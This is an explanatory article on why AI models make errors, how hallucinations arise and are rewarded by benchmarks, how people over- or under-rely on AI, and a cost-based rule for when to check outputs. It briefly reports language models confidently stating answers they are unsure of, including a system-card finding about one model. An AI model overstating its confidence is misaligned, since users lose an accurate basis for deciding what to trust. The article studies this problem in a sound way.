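# How different users should handle AI errors: expertise, training and access

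## Why AI predictions are sometimes wrong, and who has to deal with it

Most of the artificial intelligence (AI) that people meet at work or at home is a statistical model. Developers train it on many examples, and it then predicts an output for each new input, such as a label for a photograph, the probability of a disease, or the next words of a reply. A system good enough to have found users is right most of the time, but no such system is free of error. Because a wrong output often looks just like a right one, someone has to decide which outputs to act on and which to check first. That person may be an employee whose company trained its staff on the tool, a member of the public with a question, or a specialist such as a radiologist. These users differ greatly in what they know and how they can check an output.

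### How a model arrives at an answer

Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, explain to readers without technical training how AI systems learn to make predictions. They focus on military decisions, but their explanation applies to almost any current system. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image or numerical codes that stand for words. The output is also a number or a list of numbers. An engineer chooses a type of function with adjustable settings (its parameters), and a training algorithm adjusts them until the function's outputs come as close as possible to the known answers in the training examples. For neural networks, the type of function behind nearly all recent AI, this resembles maximum likelihood estimation, a statistical method that finds the settings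 under which the training examples are most probable.

A system that sorts inputs into categories learns to estimate p(y|x), the probability of each category y given the input x, and normally reports the category with the highest probability. Developers then fix the parameters and release the model. Stadelmann and colleagues know of no widely used language model that keeps learning after release, so a user who corrects an error has not repaired the model, and the next user can run into the same error.

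They illustrate the weak spot with a toy example. Suppose the true curve is y = x², and a model is fitted to only eleven points measured along it. The fitted curve lies almost exactly on the true one where the points are accurate and close together, and it is slightly off, probably tolerably so, where they have small measurement errors. But no data constrain the fit in the wide gap between the eighth and ninth points, so it drifts away from the true curve there. A more flexible function, such as a large neural network, could zigzag wildly across the same gap.

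The fitted function nevertheless has a value everywhere, because computing an output takes only an input and some arithmetic, not evidence. Given an x from the middle of the gap, it returns a y with as many decimal places as any other. If developers want the system to withhold predictions in the gap, they have to build in a way to detect the gap and an output that means "don't know".

Developers cannot work out from theory how accurate a model will be, so they measure its accuracy on data held back from training and assume that future inputs will resemble that data. An accuracy of 95% is therefore an average across kinds of cases with many examples in the data and kinds with few. Someone who deals mostly with cases that have few examples (rare diseases, small towns, unusual contracts) should expect a higher error rate than the average.

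*Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* shows how language models respond when they have no data on a subject. Researchers asked 57 models about 200 made-up species names, using a prompt that explicitly allowed the answer "NA" for an unknown species. The models still put the non-existent species into a category in 33.6% of 11,399 replies, with rates ranging from 0.5% for the best model to 92% for the worst. The best was gpt-5-nano, a small model that did slightly better than the larger gpt-5. Any fitted function will produce some output where it has no data, but how often users receive that output depends a good deal on how developers trained the model.

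### Repeatable answers and correct ones

Errors of this sort are stochastic errors, which are wrong outputs that result from a model's statistical way of predicting. We can estimate how often they occur but cannot predict whether a given output will be wrong, much as an insurer can estimate how many houses will catch fire but not which ones. The model itself need not behave randomly. An image classifier with fixed parameters can return the same label for the same image every time, but nobody can say beforehand which of the next hundred images it will mislabel.

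A systematic error recurs for a certain kind of input or person, so asking again does not reveal it. Stadelmann and colleagues give an example from a reasoning model, a language model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. A user described a surgeon, said that the surgeon was the boy's father, and asked how the surgeon was related to the boy. The model answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother and explained that the riddle plays on the assumption that surgeons are male. The web contains countless copies of a well-known riddle with that answer, and the model, trained on many of them, gave very low probability to any male answer to a question that looked similar. This is a single anecdote, but the cause is general, and anyone who understands it can probably find more such errors by changing one detail of a famous puzzle. The same mechanism can produce errors that affect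 a particular group of people, since models also learn the biased judgements in their training data.

Language models add a third thing, variation between runs, which users easily confuse with the other two. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software then usually draws one token at random, in proportion to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The same prompt can therefore produce different replies. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all of them wrong.

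A developer can switch off the randomness by having the software take the most probable token at every step. This makes replies repeatable, but not necessarily correct. In a simplified case where the model chooses between whole dates, suppose it gives one wrong date a probability of 40%, the right date 35%, and all other dates 25% between them. A user who asks a hundred times gets the right date about 35 times with random sampling, but the same wrong date every time with randomness off. The user also loses the warning that conflicting dates would have given. If the right date had the 40% instead, switching off the randomness would make the model right every time. The setting only determines whether users see the whole spread of answers or just the top-ranked one, and does not change the ranking, which comes from training.

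A model's answers can also vary from run to run while sharing a systematic error. Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, which has one. In ten trials DeepSeek-V3 answered either 2 or 3, so a majority vote would also have been wrong. Two other systems did no better, with answers as high as 7. The likely cause is that the model receives the word in chunks, roughly D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that wrote the word out letter by letter, counted correctly. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may not make this mistake. Still, comparing answers from repeated runs proves little, because conflicting answers show only that at least one is wrong, and identical answers can be wrong too.

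### Why some errors persist

Kalai and colleagues showed that a language model should produce falsehoods even if its training text contained no errors. Researchers call plausible falsehoods from a language model "hallucinations". The argument has one part for each of the two stages of training. Developers first fit the model to the patterns of a huge body of text (pretraining), then adjust it to behave as users want (post-training).

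The first part compares writing with sorting. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid ones from the training text and half of them random errors, and the task of telling which is which. Any language model can serve as a sorter: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and as an error otherwise. The threshold is one divided by the number of possible errors. A model that sorts badly is giving high probability to errors or low probability to valid statements, and Kalai and colleagues turn this into an inequality:

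error rate in generated text ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| is the number of erroneous ones. For birthdays the ratio is tiny, since each person has 364 wrong dates and only one right one. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their true share of the text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small because it pushes the model to scale those probabilities up or down if doing so would bring it closer to the data. When the ratio and δ are both small, a model that cannot tell valid statements from erroneous ones in some class must also make errors when it generates them. Models are good at recognizing and producing correct spellings because spelling has patterns, but they make errors on strangers' birthdays because a name gives no clue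 to the date.

For arbitrary facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, a pretrained model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the number of facts seen once helps estimate the number never seen. Alan Turing's estimator rests on the same idea. A naturalist who has recorded many species only once should expect to find new ones on the next walk. Einstein's birthday appears many times in the training data, and large models seldom get it wrong.

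The theorem is narrower than it may sound. It gives a minimum for pretrained models, which most users never use, under simplified assumptions. It also depends on what counts as a fact. In the earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, on which the newer work builds, a fact is any statement that the source of the training documents can produce. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a model trained on Wikipedia therefore "hallucinates" whenever it outputs something absent from Wikipedia, true or not. The 2025 version instead divides statements into valid and erroneous ones, and assumes that the training text contains only valid ones. Real text repeats many popular misconceptions, and a model that reproduces them adds errors on top of the minimum.

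Post-training ought to fix much of this by teaching models to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that it has not fully done so because of how models are scored. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine scored answers this way, with no credit for abstention (declining to answer when unsure).

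The version published in *Nature* the following year, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. One of them, o4-mini, answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy, the usual headline figure.

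The researchers propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. For a confidence threshold t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right then scores p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average if it answers, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer loses 3 points, and at t = 0.9 it loses 9. In a trial with four leading models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so a program that answered "I don't know" to everything would have beaten them. The questions were hard, and the researchers used default settings with no tuning. The arithmetic shows that benchmarks reward guessing, but not how much of the remaining error comes from that reward. Most of the researchers worked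 at OpenAI, which has an interest in the answer.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions are unanswerable, but that models can avoid falsehoods by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe an extreme case, a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does calculations, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but few people would want such a limited assistant. In the 2026 trial, the researchers had each model answer twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed, and they counted disagreement as an abstention. Errors fell in all four models, but so did accuracy, because the check discards some right answers. It also misses errors that a model repeats in both answers.

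A model's measured error rate can depend heavily on how abstentions are counted. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises the April 2026 system card (the test report that a developer publishes with a model) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. One test used deliberately hard questions in 12 languages, drawn from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. The model answered 12.1% of them incorrectly and returned "Unsure" on 55.2%. If the remaining 32.7% were all correct, about 27% of the answers it gave were wrong. The 27% rate is the relevant one for a user who has received an answer. Neither rate describes ordinary use, because the questions were chosen to cover sparsely documented subjects.

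The balance can move either way from one release to the next. Anthropic reports in its September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1 that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without web search, and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. In its July card for Opus 5, Anthropic describes a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. A model that answers "Unsure" to half of a test does not report every result with optimistic confidence, so Stadelmann and colleagues go too far when they write that AI systems do. But the lack of an "Unsure" is weak evidence that an answer is right.

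### From one image to thirty

Even a small error rate per output can make an error likely when a task needs many outputs. Stadelmann and colleagues give the example of a camera system that inspects manufactured goods. The model judges each image correctly 95% of the time, but a large item may need up to 30 images. The chance that all 30 judgements are right is 0.95³⁰, or 21.5%, so the chance of at least one error is 78.5%.

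This calculation assumes that errors are independent, so that a wrong judgement on one image doesn't change the chance of error on the other 29. The paper does not state this assumption, and it is doubtful on a factory floor. Images of the same item share the same camera, lighting and material, so errors probably cluster. If nine items in ten are easy, with a 1% error rate per image, and one in ten is hard, with a 41% rate, the average is still 5% per image, but the share of items with at least one error drops to about 33%. If the judgements on each item's 30 images were always all right or all wrong, that share would be 5%.

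Stadelmann and colleagues then conclude that one should expect every use of the system to end in a wrong overall prediction. This does not follow, because even if the errors are independent, more than one item in five gets 30 correct judgements. The average number of wrong images per item is 30 × 0.05 = 1.5, whether or not the errors cluster.

The error rate for items also differs from the error rate for images. Suppose the factory rejects an item if the system flags any of its images, the 95% accuracy applies equally to sound and defective images, and errors are independent. A sound item is then rejected 78.5% of the time, because one false alarm among its 30 images is enough. An item with a defect in one image passes only if the system misses the defect and raises no false alarm on the other 29 images, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.95²⁹, or about 1.1%. The system would therefore reject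 most good items and pass very few defective ones. This would be a costly nuisance for cheap goods but might be quite acceptable for safety-critical ones such as parachutes.

Long texts raise the same problem. When a user asks for a biography, Kalai and colleagues count the whole reply as an error if it contains any falsehood. A reply with 30 separate claims, each 95% likely to be true, is like the item with 30 images. The reader has a harder task than the factory, though, because nobody has separated the 30 claims and labelled each one.

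### Acting on outputs that may be wrong

A wrong output does no damage until somebody acts on it. Researchers use the word "reliance" for acting on an AI output. This behaviour differs from trust, which is an attitude, and Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that the two are only loosely linked. People also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, so a clerk with forty files to finish by five o'clock may well use a summary she does not much trust.

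Overreliance is accepting an AI output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one that is right. Ibrahim and colleagues use "overreliance" more broadly, to include handing a task to a system that should not have it at all. The narrower sense is easier to measure because it requires only the output, the correct answer and a record of what the user did. But by that definition, someone who accepts every output without reading it has not overrelied on a day when the system happens to make no errors, even though the habit is no safer.

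Two well-studied tendencies lead people to rely on AI too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence. It can lead a user to follow a wrong suggestion, or to overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice that one would accept from a person, often after seeing the algorithm err. With a system that is right 95% of the time, a user who accepts every output overrelies in 5% of cases, and a user who rejects every output underrelies in 95%. Rejecting every output is still the better of the two policies if a missed error does a hundred times as much harm as a needless rejection.

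Overreliance is the easier of these failures to trace in public records. Ibrahim and colleagues examined 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, and found that the number involving overreliance had grown as AI came into wider use. For this count, they defined overreliance as reliance without adequate checking. Three language models labelled the reports and all had to agree, and one of the researchers validated the labels. The database contains only what people report, and people don't report good advice that they ignored, so it cannot show which failure is more common.

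### Who meets the errors

Ibrahim and colleagues mention three situations that correspond closely to three groups of users. In one, a software developer accepts suggested code that runs well but contains a security hole. Developers in a company are trained internal users, meaning staff who use a system at work under their organisation's training, rules and supervision. If the organisation provides these, the code still has to pass automated tests and a colleague's review before it reaches a customer.

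A member of the public with no experience of chatbots or dermatology describes a rash to a chatbot and receives a plausible but wrong diagnosis. Nobody else reviews the exchange, so they have to judge the answer themselves, even though they asked because they did not know what the rash was.

In the third example, lawyers submitted a court brief with six citations to cases that a language model had made up. Lawyers are typical of a narrow expert group, a small set of users given access to a system because of their professional knowledge, as when a vendor opens a research tool only to law firms. Checking citations is routine work for lawyers, but Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that even skilled professionals accept plausible outputs when they lack the time to evaluate them or when nobody has taught them where these systems tend to fail.

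The groups overlap. A hospital radiologist belongs to the first and the third, and is also a member of the public when asking a chatbot about tax. It therefore helps to look beyond job titles to what each person can do. Stadelmann and colleagues distinguish three competences. Domain expertise is knowledge of the subject that lets a user judge an output independently. System literacy is knowledge of how the AI system works, where it fails and what its confidence signals mean. Procedural skill is the ability to carry out checks and refer doubtful cases onward under real working conditions, including time pressure.

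The lawyers had domain expertise, but they lacked system literacy if they did not realise that a language model can produce a citation in the same way as it produces any other text. The developer may have both and still approve the code without checking it properly on the evening before a release, which depends on procedural skill and on how much time the employer allows. System literacy would help the person with the rash recognise that the answer needs checking, but it would not help them identify the rash.

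This division is a proposal that still needs testing. Stadelmann and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established how much each competence contributes to catching errors, and they call for experiments on which combinations work. They have high hopes for training, including "co-learning labs" where staff practise with the system, but warn that training may also make people overconfident.

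What a user can do about an error also depends on access, which can mean permission to use a system or the means to check its output. The developer has the source code, a set of tests and a colleague at the next desk. The lawyers could have searched a database of case law. The person with the rash has a search engine and perhaps a doctor's appointment in three weeks. An organisation can change one kind of access without changing the other. For example, a hospital might sensibly restrict a tool to radiologists but not show them the patient's earlier scans, which are part of what they need to check its output. For some questions, only the means to check matters. Adam Kalai's mother can tell which of three dates on a screen, if any, is his birthday, while a professor of machine learning who sees only those dates cannot.

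## A consistent rule for deciding when to check an AI output

Checking an AI output takes time, misses some errors and occasionally leads someone to reject a correct answer, so only some outputs are worth checking. A simple calculation can identify them. A clerk, a member of the public and a specialist can all use the same formula, although they often get different results.

### The rule

Suppose a user can either act on an output without checking it or check it first. Let p be the chance that the output is wrong, and C the loss from acting on a wrong one. Acting without checking then has an expected loss of p·C, which is the average loss over many such outputs.

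A check costs k, mostly in time. It catches an error with probability d, so a wrong output still gets past it with probability 1 − d. The check can also fail the other way. The user rejects a right output with probability f and loses B by doing so, for example by redoing work that was already correct. The expected loss with a check is therefore

k + p·(1 − d)·C + (1 − p)·f·B

Checking pays when this comes to less than p·C, which simplifies to

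p·d·C > k + (1 − p)·f·B

The left side is the average harm the check prevents, and the right side is the effort of checking plus the average loss from wrongly rejected outputs.

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje et al., 2026) compared ways of timing AI advice. The findings suggest that delaying the advice and showing it selectively can reduce overreliance, but that users then also disregard correct advice more often, so a safeguard that raises d may also raise f.

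The formula assumes that a user who catches an error loses nothing more from it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) drops this assumption in a mathematical model of workers who can do a task themselves, delegate it to an AI system, or delegate it and verify the result. A worker who detects an error has to redo the task, which takes effort and may also fail. If redoing the task takes effort worth r and always succeeds, the left side of the rule becomes p·d·(C − r), so checking is worthwhile less often. However, the workers in the model never reject a correct output, which makes checking look better than it is.

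### One system, three users

In this example, a system is wrong 5% of the time (p = 0.05), acting on a wrong output costs 200, and rejecting a right one costs 20. These figures are invented, as are the values of d, f and k for the three users below, which in practice would have to be measured.

| User | d | f | k | Harm prevented | Cost of checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained clerk | 0.7 | 0.02 | 2 | 7 | 2.38 | Check |
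| Member of the public | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 2 | 3.9 | An unaided check does not pay |
| Expert | 0.95 | 0.05 | 10 | 9.5 | 10.95 | Do not check every case |
| Expert, flagged case (p = 0.2) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 10 | 38 | 10.8 | Check |

Without a check, each user has an expected loss of 10 per output. Checking lowers the clerk's expected loss to 5.38 but raises the member of the public's to 11.9, because the member of the public catches only one error in five and rejects one right answer in ten. The expert is the best checker of the three but should not check every output, since each check costs five times as much as the clerk's. If a warning flag raises the chance of error in a particular case to 20%, the check is well worth its cost.

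The expert's result is a close call. If a wrong output cost 231 instead of 200, the expert should check every case. Solving the rule for p shows how close each user is to changing course:

p* = (k + f·B) / (d·C + f·B)

Checking is worthwhile above this error rate, which is 1.7% for the clerk, 5.8% for the expert and 9.5% for the member of the public. This form is also easier to use, because the clerk does not need an exact value for p, only good reason to think it is above or below 1.7%.

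### When a check does not pay

A member of the public who skips the check still has an expected loss of 10 per output. The rule shows only that checking unaided would not reduce this loss, not that they should accept the output.

A third option is to ignore the output, which costs B whenever the output was right, or (1 − p)·B on average. At an error rate of 5% that comes to 19, so the member of the public does better by accepting. Above 9.1%, ignoring the output is better than accepting it. An unaided check is better than accepting only above 9.5%, where ignoring is better than both. With these figures, the member of the public should never check unaided, whatever the error rate. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026), a mathematical analysis of AI summaries of research papers, similarly finds that once verification costs enough, readers need only compare trusting the summary with ignoring it.

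The clerk should accept outputs with an error rate below 1.7%, check those between 1.7% and 22%, and discard those above 22%. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) derives the same pattern for a system that gives each answer an unreliable score that takes little effort to produce. The best policy has two thresholds and uses more demanding checks only for scores between them.

Higher stakes do not always call for more checking either. At an error rate of 5%, the clerk should accept outputs when an error costs less than 68, check them up to about 1,108, and discard them beyond that, because the check misses 30% of errors and those misses then cost too much. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which deals with AI agents that act on stored information, likewise finds that the demand for verification can rise with the stakes and then collapse. Discarding an output therefore has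 to be an option from the start, not only once the effort available for checking has run out. If the clerk caught every error and never rejected a correct output, checking would remain worthwhile however high the stakes, provided it cost less than the 19 lost by discarding everything.

A member of the public can do little about the remaining loss of 10, but the provider of the system can do several things:

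- **Lower the loss.** Halving the error rate halves the loss, and so does halving the cost of each error, for example by making a transaction reversible. A link to a reliable source might raise d from 0.2 to 0.6, so that checking pays and the expected loss falls to 7.9.
- **Refer the user to a person.** If that person is wrong 1% of the time and costs 5 per case, the expected loss is 7.
- **Not offer the use.** If an error cost 1,000, the expected loss would be 50 without a check and 43.9 with one. Withdrawing the system would cost users only 19 on average in lost benefits.

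These averages also don't show who bears the loss. With the original figures, nineteen users in twenty gain 20 each and the twentieth loses 200. The total is positive, but a provider may reasonably find this unacceptable if the same kind of person always bears the loss.

### Reasons to write the rule down

If an organisation writes down its figures and the resulting thresholds, everyone with the same kind of case takes the same action, and the organisation can correct a wrong figure once for everybody. If staff judge each case themselves, two clerks may treat the same output differently, and one clerk may treat it differently on different days. A written rule therefore makes decisions more consistent, but only an experiment could show that it also leads to smaller losses than case-by-case judgement.

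There is evidence that people who decide case by case tend to check less when they should check more. Huang and colleagues cite studies in which people relied more on AI for harder and less predictable tasks, even when the AI was less accurate on them, and other work in which people scrutinised outputs less when they were short of time or the task was complex. The rule calls for more checking when p is higher, because a check is then more valuable. People do respond to the stakes, though. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments, notes that people are less likely to overrely on AI when a right answer is clearly worth the effort, as with an email to a boss compared with judging the sentiment of a tweet.

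Seeing the AI's answer can also change how sure people feel. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment by researchers at French and Italian universities in which participants said "I don't know" 44% of the time without AI advice and 3% of the time with it. Their confidence rose from 30% to 76%, while their accuracy fell from 27% to 9%. For accuracy to fall that far, the AI must have been wrong on many of the questions, so the drop does not describe ordinary use. But someone whose doubts disappear on reading an answer is badly placed to decide then whether to check it, whereas a threshold chosen beforehand does not depend on how convincing the answer looks.

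Telling people the error rate may not be enough. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1994 study of an expert system, an early kind of decision aid. Information about the system helped users judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

A written rule also specifies whose losses count. In the model by Huang and colleagues, workers weigh their own effort against their own gains and losses, which may differ from their employer's. Suppose an error costs the employer 2,000 but the clerk only 200, perhaps through a smaller bonus. With the clerk's other figures unchanged, checking benefits the clerk only if d is above 0.238. A clerk who catches 25% of errors will therefore check every output, while one who catches 23% will check none. The employer's expected loss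 is about 77 per output with the first clerk and 100 with the second, although their abilities are almost equal.

Huang and colleagues prove that such sudden changes occur in a wide class of models, even when every worker is fully rational and has no bias towards the AI. They have not shown how often this happens in real offices. If it does happen there, the employer has to set C equal to its own loss and give staff paid time for the checks, because reminding them to be careful will not solve the problem.

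### Where the rule breaks down

The rule depends on accurate figures, and p is often unknown. An organisation can estimate it by checking a sample thoroughly. If 59 randomly chosen outputs contain no errors, the organisation can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. To be equally confident that it is below the clerk's threshold of 1.7%, it needs about 174 outputs without an error. The clerk's ordinary checks are not thorough enough for this because they catch only 70% of errors, so a true error rate of 5% would appear as 3.5%, before counting any false alarms.

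Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, develop a more elaborate version for organisations that want to release some outputs without review. In the workflow they study, one AI component writes an answer and a second scores it from 0 to 1. If the score is too low, the first can revise the answer. A release rule sets the minimum score and the maximum number of attempts, and a task with no passing answer goes to a human expert.

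Before the system goes into use, experts judge a sample of the answers that would have passed. The organisation then uses a statistical test, corrected for testing many rules at once, to approve only release rules whose error rate is demonstrably below a chosen limit. It adopts the approved rule that seems likely to release the most answers.

Cho and Sun tried this on questions about financial reports, with a 5% limit on errors. As the experts judged more answers, the average share of tasks released without review rose from 2.5% to 24.17%, while about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Simpler methods that relied on consistently high scores either exceeded the limit or released at most 1.3% of tasks. Cho and Sun also prove that raising the minimum score does not necessarily lower the error rate, so an organisation cannot use a strict minimum score as a substitute for a sample of judged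 answers. Because the limit applies to the share of errors and not to how serious they are, a release rule could meet it and still let through the few errors that matter most.

An estimate from a sample is uncertain. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) first assumes that the AI's accuracy is known, then estimates it from a pilot sample and studies how the added uncertainty affects the validity of the conclusions and the cost of reaching them. When errors are expensive, a cautious organisation would use the upper end of the plausible range for p in the checking rule.

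Even a good estimate of the average p can mislead if p varies from case to case. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction* (2026) gives the example of a student who uses an AI system to fix an essay's grammar and then trusts it without hesitation to recommend an itinerary for an unfamiliar city. An error rate measured on grammar is little help in judging the itinerary.

Sorting cases by risk can greatly reduce losses. Suppose the expert's system flags one output in five, and that 20% of flagged outputs and 1.25% of the others are wrong. The average error rate is still 5%. An expert who applies the rule to that average checks nothing and loses an average of 10 per output. Checking only the flagged outputs cuts the average loss to 4.56.

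A model update can make all these figures out of date. Cho and Sun's guarantee holds only if both AI components stay the same after the experts judge the sample. Vendors often replace models, and the new version may have a different error rate or make errors that are harder to spot. After an update, it is sensible to return to a cautious value of p until a new sample is available.

The value of d also depends on which errors occur and what the user can consult. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) argue in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that if all errors were random and undetectable, people should always follow an AI that is more accurate than they are and never follow one that is less accurate. That is right for someone who can only look at the output, because d is then zero. But a lawyer with a case-law database can find an invented citation even if it fits no pattern.

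### Two measures of reliance

To find out whether people rely on AI in the right cases, researchers need to know what they would have done without it. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have each participant make a decision, see the AI's advice and then make a final decision. They leave out the cases in which the first decision already matches the advice, because nobody can tell whether the participant then relied on the AI or on their own judgement. Two measures remain:

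- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which the person switches to the right answer, out of all cases in which they start out wrong and the AI is right.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which the person keeps the right answer, out of all cases in which they start out right and the AI is wrong.

Here is an invented record of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, in which people never change their minds when the AI agrees with them.

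| First decision | AI advice | Final decision matches the AI | Final decision differs from the AI | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 90 | 60 | Relative AI reliance: 90/150 = 60% |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 30 | Relative self-reliance: 30/40 = 75% |
| Right | Right | 800 | 0 | Left out |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | Left out |

Someone who always knew when to follow the AI would score 100% on both measures. A person who accepts everything scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

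These percentages have the wrong denominators for the checking rule. In the rule, d is a share of all wrong outputs, here 30 out of 50, or 60%, and f is a share of all right outputs, here 60 out of 950, or 6.3%. Someone who used 40% for f, because relative AI reliance is 60%, would overestimate the number of wrongly rejected outputs more than sixfold. The two measures are better suited to finding out whether people can tell good advice from bad when they disagree with it.

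High scores also do not guarantee that people should overrule the AI at all. In the table, people are right 84% of the time on their own and 92% with advice, but the AI alone is right 95% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance "appropriate" only if the person and the AI together do better than either alone, which this group does not.

The participants in their own study failed it too. The 200 people, recruited online, judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and the analysis covered 199 of them. One group saw only the AI's verdict, while the other also saw highlighted words that had influenced it. Relative AI reliance was 29.59% in the first group and 38.87% in the second, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Relative self-reliance barely differed, at 71.87% and 69.45%.

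Ignoring most of the AI's advice was not obviously a mistake in Schemmer and colleagues' study, although they interpret the low figures for AI reliance as severe underreliance. The AI was normally 86% accurate, but they selected the reviews so that it was right on exactly half of them, and they did not tell participants how accurate it was. Advice that is right half the time on a yes-or-no question is no more accurate than a coin toss.

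### What the 2026 reviews criticise

Raees and Papangelis examined 22 experiments and found that researchers use three incompatible ways of classifying the same behaviour. Ten experiments used a traditional view, which counts every accepted wrong output as overreliance, ten used the measures by Schemmer and colleagues, and two used a "dominance" view, which classifies the AI's influence as beneficial or detrimental. The dominance view includes a category called "beneficial over-reliance", for people who rightly drop a wrong answer in favour of the AI's. For the invented record above, the traditional view gives an overreliance rate of 20 out of 50, or 40%. Leaving out the cases in which both the person and the AI were wrong gives 10 out of 40, or 25%.

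*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with listings from the German market, uses another pair of terms: "corrective override" for rejecting wrong advice and "detrimental override" for rejecting right advice. The share of wrong outputs that users reject corresponds to d in the checking rule, and the share of right outputs they reject corresponds to f, at least when the decision to override amounts to the check.

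Some common measures leave out correctness. Eight of the 22 experiments reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) shows why such measures are not enough. In four diagnostic studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, agreement with the AI reached 81%, but its effect on the quality of decisions varied widely. Clinicians who agree with an AI may have reached the same conclusion on their own. In the studies of MRI scans, clinicians tended to stick to their first judgement, which limited any benefit from the advice.

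The choice of participants and tasks is a more serious obstacle to finding realistic values for the rule. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers (people paid to do small online jobs). About 45% set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise, and seven used a simulated AI instead of a real one. A detection rate from such an experiment may be a fair guess at d for a member of the public with an unfamiliar problem, but not for a radiologist. Thirteen experiments measured overreliance and only eight measured underreliance, so there is less evidence about f than about d.

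Most of the experiments also involved one-off choices between accepting and rejecting advice, with a single right answer. People who use a system every day may change how much they rely on it, and a user of a text generator may keep half a paragraph and rewrite the rest. A separate review, *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?* (Raees, Khan and colleagues, 2026), also concludes that research has largely neglected realistic decisions. It adds that getting users to engage with advice has drawbacks. An experiment that pays people to consider every case may therefore find a higher d than an office would get, and miss part of k.

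More open-ended tasks can help if participants have realistic means of checking. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) used three 15-minute tasks. In one, people ranked 15 items by their importance for survival in a desert or on the moon, without outside information, so they could catch errors only with what they already knew. In another, people planned a trip with an AI that might give outdated information, and a sign of overreliance was failing to check it with another tool. The trip task is much closer to the situation of someone at home with a search engine.

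## How users form and revise their expectations of error

To apply the checking rule, users need a value for p, the chance that an output is wrong, but few have a measured one. Most rely on what they have heard, how the system comes across and which errors they happen to notice. A user's expectation is calibrated if it matches how often and where the system errs. Someone who estimates the average error rate correctly is still badly calibrated if they expect errors on hard questions and the system makes them on easy ones.

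### Before the first answer

Users have some expectation of error before they type anything. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* describes research by Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan on one source of this expectation. We infer what other people know from small samples of their behaviour. If a friend often corrects grammar, for example, we assume that the friend also writes good sentences. The researchers argue that people generalise about language models in the same way. Such inferences work fairly well for people, whose skills tend to go together, but a model that writes a competent essay may miscount the letters in a word. The habit therefore leads users to expect a model to make the kinds of errors a person would.

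General opinions about AI also influence how much error users expect. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries. About 46% agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, and 43% called it dangerous. People with a more favourable view were more likely to follow an AI's advice. But spam filters, chatbots and scan readers have different error rates, so a single opinion about AI is unlikely to be accurate for all of them.

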